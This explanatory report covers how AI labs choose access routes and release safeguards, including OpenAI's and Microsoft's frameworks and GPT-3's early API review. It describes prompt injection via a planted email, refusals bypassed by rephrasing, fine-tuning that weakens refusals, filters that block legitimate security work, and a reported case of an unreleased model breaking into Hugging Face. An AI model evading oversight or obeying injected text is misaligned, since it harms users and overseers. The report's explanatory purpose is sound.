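# How frontier AI labs decide to release APIs, custom models and app marketplaces

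## The ways developers reach a frontier model and what each one changes

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most people encounter a lab's models in a chat product that the lab designs and runs, but other companies also build the same models into online shops' help chats, code editors and office software. A company or programmer who builds software on a lab's model is a developer, and the people who use that software are its end users. For each new model, the lab must decide which ways of accessing it to offer, to whom and on what conditions.

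The basic route is the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send requests to a model running on the lab's computers. Cloud companies resell access to many of the same models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, on Anthropic's own API and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Google's cloud, a customer can choose between a service that Anthropic operates and one that Google manages.

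Customers can also adapt a model. A user can create a custom GPT by giving ChatGPT instructions, files and tools, without changing the underlying model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, by training it further on examples the customer supplies. Labs make some adaptations themselves. A permissive variant refuses fewer requests in one field, such as computer security, and the lab offers it only to users it has vetted. Anthropic, for instance, restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, to organisations that have completed its verification programmes.

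Finally, labs run directories of third-party apps and connectors. A connector lets a model read from or act in an outside service, such as a mailbox or a company's file store. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared technical standard for such connections.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the shop's help window and asks where her parcel is. The shop's software sends the model a system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions ("you are a support assistant, discuss only orders and returns"), followed by the earlier messages, perhaps her order record, and her question. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI may also insert its own message, and the developer may not know it is there. The model then generates either an answer or a request to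 use a tool, such as a lookup of the tracking number. If it requests the lookup, a program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The shop's software receives the finished text and displays it.

Safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk from the model's use, can be applied at several points on this path. The lab can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also run classifiers, which are separate automated systems that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless and can block them. OpenAI delays the start of answers to some suspect API users while it runs extra checks, and shows no text if the request fails them. The interface designer can limit what people can type and see. Whoever holds the account records can warn, slow down or ban the user.

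None of these measures is reliable alone. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that filters need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. Refusal training also helps, but users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Bengio and colleagues suggest combining the measures, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another.

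The route a developer uses removes some of these layers from the lab's control. Refusal training and classifiers usually apply wherever the lab hosts the model, but the interface and the end users' accounts belong to whoever built the app. OpenAI draws the same distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says that the specification covers the model, while monitoring, policy enforcement and product features are further layers of the system that people use.

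### What changes from route to route

The most visible difference is who controls the standing instructions. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then the developer's instructions, then the end user's, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. A shop can therefore limit the model to orders and returns, and the model should follow the shop over the customer. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects apps with needlessly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors.

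Some of OpenAI's promises apply only to its own products. In ChatGPT, it commits to providing easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to being open about the rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages API customers to follow these principles but does not require them to. The maker of a custom GPT has the same place as a developer in the ranking of instructions, but the promises still apply because custom GPTs run inside ChatGPT. API customers can also submit "assistant" messages that the model never generated, which lets them give the model a false record of having agreed to something.

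The lab also knows less about the end users of an API than about those of a chat product. It has the developer's account instead of the end user's, and the model cannot detect whether a separate end user exists. OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, such as an email address the developer has scrambled so that OpenAI cannot read it. The code lets OpenAI block one person instead of penalising the whole organisation. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

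The identifiers are optional. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar feature, user profiles, for platforms and resellers with many customers of their own. These codes link a person's requests without revealing who the person is, but they are only as reliable as the developer's sign-up process. Someone OpenAI has blocked can return under a new code if the developer lets them open a second account. Data retention rules also limit what a lab can review. Anthropic requires data for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be stored for 30 days. Unless it expressly agrees otherwise, it excludes both models from zero data retention, under which a provider stores nothing after processing.

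Software can send a model thousands of requests overnight, far more than a person typing one message at a time. Since October 2026 Anthropic has let an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools) write a program that runs many more agents in phases, for jobs such as reviewing hundreds of documents. Labs slow this down with rate limits, and price also discourages heavy use. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. High volume is useful for honest work such as document review, but also for training a rival model on the outputs, which is called distillation.

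Most routes do not change the model's weights, but fine-tuning does, and it can weaken the refusals the model learned in earlier training. To make a permissive variant, the lab may retrain the model or only relax the classifiers around it, and in both cases the lab makes the change and chooses who gets the result.

Tools and data determine how much damage a bad answer can do. A wrong answer in a chat can mislead the reader, but OpenAI points out that a tool call may send an email or delete a file, which may be difficult or impossible to undo. Outside data also allow prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, an attacker could send an email telling the model to add a customer's details to a web address and open it, which would reveal those details to the site's owner.

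Under OpenAI's rule, text from tools has no authority by default. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic added a technical restriction to the web-fetching tool in its hosted service for agents. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in places such as the user's message or a search result. It returns an error for an address that appears only in an attached document or the model's own output. Developers who build their own web-fetching tool directly on the API have to add any such restriction themselves.

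A lab can withdraw access on every route discussed here, because the model never leaves computers that the lab or a cloud company controls. OpenAI (2024) made this a main argument for hosted access in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. It reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. The reasoning is sound, but OpenAI sells hosted access and does not report what the hackers did next. The case is therefore better evidence that a lab can close accounts than that closing them stops the activity.

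| Route | Standing instructions | Whom the lab can identify | Automated volume | Weights | Tools and data | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Lab | Account holder | Low | Unchanged | Lab's tools, connectors the user adds | Lab, from one user |
| API | Developer, within the lab's rules | Developer; end users only by code | High | Unchanged | Whatever the developer connects | Lab, from a developer or one coded user |
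| Cloud resale | Developer, within the lab's rules | Often less than on the lab's own API | High | Unchanged | As for the API, with differences between clouds | Lab or cloud company |
| Custom GPT | Its maker, within the lab's rules | Maker and account holder | Low | Unchanged | Files and tools the maker adds | Lab, from maker or user |
| Fine-tuned model | Developer, within the lab's rules | As for the API | High | Changed by the customer's examples | As for the API | Lab, from the customer |
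| Permissive variant | Developer, within looser rules | Vetted user or organisation | High | Lab may change them | As for the API | Lab, from the vetted user |
| Directory of apps or connectors | Lab or developer; the app adds tool descriptions | Account holder and app maker | Depends on the product | Unchanged | Outside services and private files | Lab, by removing the app |

### One model in a chat product and in a shop's help window

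The shop's customer might write, halfway through her complaint about the parcel, that she sees no point in going on. She might also have written this to the same model in the lab's chat product.

In the lab's own app, the lab would have written the system prompt. Anthropic starts every conversation in its Claude apps with one that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as factual and objective discussion. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to this text do not apply to the API. The lab would also hold the user's account and provide the button for reporting a bad answer. The shop's chat window lacks these layers, but the refusal training still applies, as do the rules that developers cannot override, the lab's classifiers and the lab's power to suspend the shop.

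Researchers have found that a model can answer differently through the raw API than in a chat interface. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a test of how models protect a user at risk, none of four models confirmed the user's safety in thirty responses through the raw API, but all four did so in at least one of the interface conditions. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected the GPT responses in a task-oriented ChatGPT interface instead of the standard chat. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tracked eight behaviours and found that GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times more often in chat than through the API. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, with more of the harmful behaviours in chat.

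*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models given psychological questionnaires scored lower on hostility through the API than in chat. This evidence is weaker, but it also counts against the idea that chat is always the gentler setting. A safety result from one route is therefore a poor guide to another, in either direction. A raw API test also doesn't settle how the shop's bot would behave, because the shop adds its own system prompt, which might tell the model to fetch a member of staff or to talk only about parcels.

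The shop is therefore responsible for many of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to API customers, cloud customers and end users, requires a consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, either by the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* is mostly advice. It recommends using OpenAI's free moderation service or building a filter, having users log in, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, attacking the bot before launch to find weaknesses, and giving customers a human-monitored way to report problems. If the shop serves users under 18, OpenAI refers it to separate guidance.

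Businesses have more duties when the stakes are higher. If the customer had asked an insurer's bot about a claim, Anthropic would require a qualified person with authority to change the result to review the model's recommendation before the insurer acted on it. The insurer would also have to tell the customer that it had used AI. It could skip the human review if the decision was simply to pay the claim and the law allowed it.

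### What developers and wide access contribute

Developers can weaken a lab's safeguards, but they can also add their own. A lab's chat product has to handle any request from anyone, while a shop building on the API knows its customers, what they come for and what a correct answer looks like, so it can build something much narrower. OpenAI suggests that developers match a customer's query to an existing support article where possible, which can be safer than having the model write a new answer. It also suggests offering a menu where users don't need to type freely. In high-stakes fields, the developer can have an expert review the model's output before it affects anyone. OpenAI acknowledges that the model itself rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist around it.

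A lab also learns things from wide access that it cannot learn before release. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI argued that research and testing cannot predict all the ways people will use a model, good or bad, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. OpenAI has a commercial reason to believe this, but it also suggested in the same comment that if a model proves dangerous, a lab might limit API access for a while and warn the operators of critical infrastructure first so that they can prepare, even though limiting access would cost OpenAI sales.

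Restricting access can also obstruct legitimate work. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting against suspicious users can hinder beneficial safety research. A security firm that attacks a client's network with permission may send a model much the same requests as a criminal would. Anthropic's policy allows the firm's work, but where its real-time filters would block such users, it has them apply for adjusted access.

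## The labs' written criteria for release and who applies them

Before a lab chooses which access routes to offer, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Several labs have published frameworks for making this decision about their most capable models. The frameworks follow a similar design, in which the lab names a few dangers and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability chosen in advance. The lab then tests new models against the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any that reach one. The frameworks deal mainly with what a model can do, and much more briefly with who can use it and how.

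OpenAI has two such documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out the company's own process for its most dangerous models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

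The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. Most of the harm that a custom chatbot or a mailbox connector could do, such as leaking a customer list, falls far below both thresholds. OpenAI handles lesser harms through usage policies and other safeguards, so a decision to open an app directory may never reach the people who apply these frameworks.

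### How a release decision runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release externally. The decision to offer a newly trained model through the API has six steps.

**Capability evaluation.** OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and run it at its highest settings with the best available supporting software. The biology tests, for example, cover whether the model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work and whether it can order materials online. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Staff record the results in a Capabilities Report.

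These tests have known gaps. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. An API customer can hold thousands of multi-turn conversations, and so may find behavior that a short test missed.

The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level in any of three fields.

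| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
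| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Test scores alone don't settle the decision, because the group also judges how reliable the tests were. OpenAI says in the Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

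OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity. For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, it requires only stronger security around the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text it had to "halt further development" until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve.

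**Safeguards assessment.** When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways this particular release could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a method of measuring them and a result that would be good enough. It records all of this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

To argue that a model is safe to release despite the risk of malicious users, OpenAI can make any of three claims: the model reliably refuses to give dangerous help, monitoring will catch malicious users before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access will not misuse the model. For a model in the API, OpenAI might support the first claim with results from expert attackers, and the second with the time its staff take to fix a known way around the refusals. For the third, it might test how many accounts a banned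 person can open before anyone notices.

The choice of release route affects the assessment most directly through the safeguards available. OpenAI lists identity checks, rate limits and control over who can fine-tune the model among its possible safeguards. A model that fails the assessment for open API access might therefore pass it for a small group of vetted laboratories.

OpenAI also assesses whether the model could cause severe harm on its own initiative. The company might argue that the model cannot carry out a severely harmful task alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems can stop it, or that it lacks the necessary permissions. Connecting the model to more tools could weaken the last argument even if the model stayed the same.

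The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. The framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. This lets experts use their judgement where the measurements are poor, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that the group decided wrongly.

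The group also considers what other companies have already released. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, because holding back one model does less good when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The danger is that each lab will use the others as an excuse. To guard against this, OpenAI requires that the change not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that the company announce it publicly, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. Even under these conditions, OpenAI's safeguards could fall well below the level it first promised.

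At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the advisory group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster", or delay a decision by withholding its view. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms.

**Board oversight.** The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different one. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval before release, so the committee might not act until customers already have the model. For the EU, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee these risks.

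OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major releases, though it may redact or summarise them. It also keeps an internal record of the reports and the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

### The 2026 rewrite and reviews at each stage

In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious problem for any framework built on thresholds, because the lab chooses safeguards to match its estimate of the model's abilities. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards will be too weak.

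On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It said it was doing so because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and because GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. It is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20% to the computing needed.

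OpenAI kept using the 2025 version in the meantime. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at Critical and linked to the 2025 text. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to set down its new practices. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by mid-November, when Kumari still described its testing as taking place under the Preparedness Framework.

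In the September document, which concerns training, OpenAI says it now believes that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It wants these documents to become "safety cases", the structured arguments from evidence that industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI says it is working towards this goal, and admits that making such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft will be hard.

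OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the idea to the whole life of a model. OpenAI divides that life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

1. In research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access.
2. In internal deployment, OpenAI employees use it for practical work.
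3. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access.

During training, OpenAI relies most on closed environments and monitoring, because it knows less about how the model will behave. Later, the model needs access to real systems to be useful, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour, limits in the surrounding software and live monitoring. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, employees can then give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. The same report describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

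These reviews fill a gap, because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's November post is less definite than the 2025 framework about who signs off. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports for every covered deployment. In the post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may just be loose, or only some decisions may reach the group.

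### Whether a new route or a changed model needs a fresh assessment

Suppose that six months after releasing the model in the API, OpenAI wants to let customers fine-tune it. The weights that passed the first assessment haven't changed, but customers will soon be able to change them and perhaps weaken the refusals that the Safeguards Report relied on.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features". But the change must also make one of the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", so someone at OpenAI has to judge whether the old reports still hold before a new assessment begins. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but only if someone brings them to it.

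OpenAI's framework doesn't specifically mention new APIs, cloud partners or app directories. Each could count as a significant change or a significant new feature, but OpenAI could also argue that the old reports still apply. The rule is looser for models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below the High level. These ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant rise in capability. That is reasonable for a small, cheap copy, but less so when the alteration removes refusals, because a model can comply with more requests without becoming more capable.

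Under its Governance Framework, OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by EU law if something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, and new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. It considers the model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, but the framework does not list a new release route as a trigger for updating the report.

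Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, has two levels of testing. Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, for early signs of five dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that does well enough on these tests then goes through a deeper assessment of the dangerous capabilities themselves. Microsoft rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release, with the aim of bringing the rating down to low or medium.

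Fine-tuning can trigger either level. After a model's first deeper assessment, Microsoft will repeat it if the risk changes materially, and its first example of such a change is "the ability to fine-tune the model". Offering fine-tuning can therefore be enough to prompt a repeat, even before any customer uses it. Microsoft's framework is clearer than OpenAI's on this point, although Microsoft still has to judge whether the change is material. If a model never needed a deeper assessment, Microsoft relies on the general tests, which it repeats at least every six months.

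Microsoft also runs the general tests when it fine-tunes a model itself with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it does not know the original figure for another company's model, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 1,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per pass. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ threshold is almost three million times higher. Small fine-tuning projects therefore do not trigger the tests under this rule, even though a small set of harmful examples may be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

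| Framework | New access route | Fine-tuning feature | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not named; covered if it is a significant change that outdates an existing report | Named as an example of such a change | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Not named; new report if uses or integrations materially raise the risk | Not named | New report if further training materially changes capability; lighter tests possible |
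| Microsoft, Governance Framework | Not named; new assessment if the risk changes materially | Named as an example of such a change | General tests above a third of the original computing; deeper assessment if the change may affect a dangerous capability |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied new assessments to a model's progress. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for one when a model had advanced fourfold in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents, so these figures describe only their early approach. Regular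 tests can track gradual improvement, but a new fine-tuning service for an unchanged model wouldn't trigger them.

### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with further duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. The main duty on distribution channels is for the provider to record in its technical documentation how it distributes the model. The provider does not need a regulator's permission to add a channel.

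A new channel can still prompt a review if it changes the risk. OpenAI says the Code requires it to reconsider its report on a model when new integrations materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip that update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Under the first exception, OpenAI could skip the update for a model that had stayed the same while gaining thousands of new connectors, but it would still have to reconsider the report if those connectors materially increased the risk.

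The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also address who is responsible for a model after someone else has changed it. They suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft uses the same fraction for its tests. Most API customers who fine-tune a model will use far less compute than that, so they do not take over the provider's duties.

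California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law does not list offering an unchanged model through a new channel as a trigger for a report.

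The Act lets companies decide much of what "substantially modified" means. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. OpenAI uses its Governance Framework for this purpose, but the document doesn't define a substantial modification. The closest passages are its examples of material change under EU law and its possible triggers for lighter tests. Neither the Act nor OpenAI's document makes clear, for example, whether a variant that refuses less but is no more capable needs a new report. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

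### Whether OpenAI follows its own procedures

A written release process only helps if decisions go through it. The best evidence on this point comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a video deposition shown in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

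*Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, and she could have been penalized for lying, but she also runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The reported testimony concerns a false statement about whether the model needed a review and does not prove that the model was released without one.

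The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so we can't tell from the verdict whether Murati's account is right.

Press reports describe a separate episode in 2022, in which OpenAI's board was told that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved several GPT-4 features, including fine-tuning, when it had not approved all of them. Murati's testimony is about another incident and doesn't confirm this account, so it remains an allegation. If it is true, the safety board did its job, but someone misreported its decisions to the directors. They could have discovered the error only by asking for the safety board's own records. OpenAI's present framework would help directors check such reports because it requires the company to document the advisory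 group's decisions and reasoning, but they would still have to ask for those records.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Governance Framework, published two months before the reported change, lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose updates to it.

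Critics also question how independent the board is. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. Most of the people who could reverse a release for safety reasons therefore also have a duty to the business that wants to sell it, though this doesn't prove that the committee gives in to commercial pressure.

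In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claims that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements go further than the Preparedness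 Framework, under which OpenAI decides case by case whether a release needs outside testing.

The extent of the assessors' access is in dispute. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there is no industry standard for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

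These limits matter because employees often know about problems that never reach a formal report, such as a skipped review. The four groups' announced tasks also cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, but not how OpenAI decides to open an API, a fine-tuning service or an app directory.

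## The GPT-3 API, from approving each application to open sign-up

OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020, well before it had a Preparedness Framework. The API ran GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on about half a trillion words of internet text, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a developer who wanted a translator could type a few sentences with their translations, add a new sentence, and often get its translation back.

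AI researchers at the time normally published their models so that others could check and build on them. OpenAI had already departed from this custom once, in 2019, when it at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it worried that people might use the model to write phishing emails. It saw no significant misuse and eventually published the full weights. With GPT-3, it kept the weights private and let outsiders use the model through the API.

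OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, the models were so expensive to run that publishing them would mostly have helped large companies. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics chip of the time could hold. Third, OpenAI could start with a few users and adjust their access in response to misuse, an argument for hosted access that it repeated in 2024. The commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, so we can't tell from the decision how much each one mattered to OpenAI.

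### What a developer had to show before launch

Developers first joined a waiting list, and OpenAI vetted them before they could experiment. They needed a second approval, called a production review, before an application could go live. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a programming guide to GPT-3, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately and without warning, perhaps permanently.

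The rule applied even to applications that never displayed GPT-3's text. On OpenAI's forum, a developer called s1 described a program that used GPT-3 to find musicians' names in comments, matched them against a database and discarded the output. Someone writing as a member of the review team replied that this still counted as going live.

OpenAI listed five questions that it asked in these reviews:

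- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

How open-ended an application was mattered most when people could use it to produce large amounts of text on any subject with little effort. OpenAI suggested ways to narrow an application, such as having a person check the output, filtering it, or keeping the model to one topic.

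In an early version of its review form, OpenAI asked developers to describe the use in no more than five lines and record a video of the application, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers also had to state how much text a user could enter and receive, and what safeguards they had built. OpenAI usually replied within two working days, so it was relying on a short demonstration and the developer's assurances.

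Developers also requested a quota, which capped how much text they could generate. Price alone would not have stopped a spammer. According to the form, $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens on the most expensive model, enough for almost 17,000 short posts at 100 tokens each, including the prompt.

OpenAI could still end access after approving an application. It said it would do so for uses that caused or were meant to cause physical, emotional or psychological harm, including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It would also cut off applications with too few protections against misuse by their end users, so even a well-meaning developer could lose access.

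### Two applications under the guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines divided uses into those it almost always approved, those it decided case by case and those it did not allow. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* works through a low-risk example called GPT Answers, which answers questions only from a file that the developer has written. A tool that writes social media posts on request is a high-risk example. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators.

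| OpenAI's question | GPT Answers | Social media post generator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use supported? | Yes, "Almost-always approvable" | No |
| How open-ended is it? | Limited to the developer's file | Writes about anything |
| How risky is it? | A wrong answer may mislead the person who asked | One user can fake the opinions of thousands |
| How will the developer deal with misuse? | The fixed file prevents most of it | Filters may miss posts that look harmless one at a time |
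| Who are the end users? | People with questions on one subject | Anyone who signs up |

GPT Answers would probably have passed, although OpenAI decided case by case. The post generator would have failed on the first question. Its developer could have offered to have a person approve every post, but that person might have been the spammer.

Chatbots were harder to judge. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer describes a general-knowledge bot built on GPT-3 that gave good advice about visiting Hawaii but said that using a particular racist word was not racist, however the developer phrased the question. Limiting the bot's topics might have prevented this, but it would also have removed much of the point of a general-knowledge bot.

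Developers also had to be honest about where their apps' text came from. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, Harish asked whether developers had to name OpenAI. Someone replied that they did not, but quoted a guideline against misleading end users into thinking that a human had written the responses.

### The end of the waiting list

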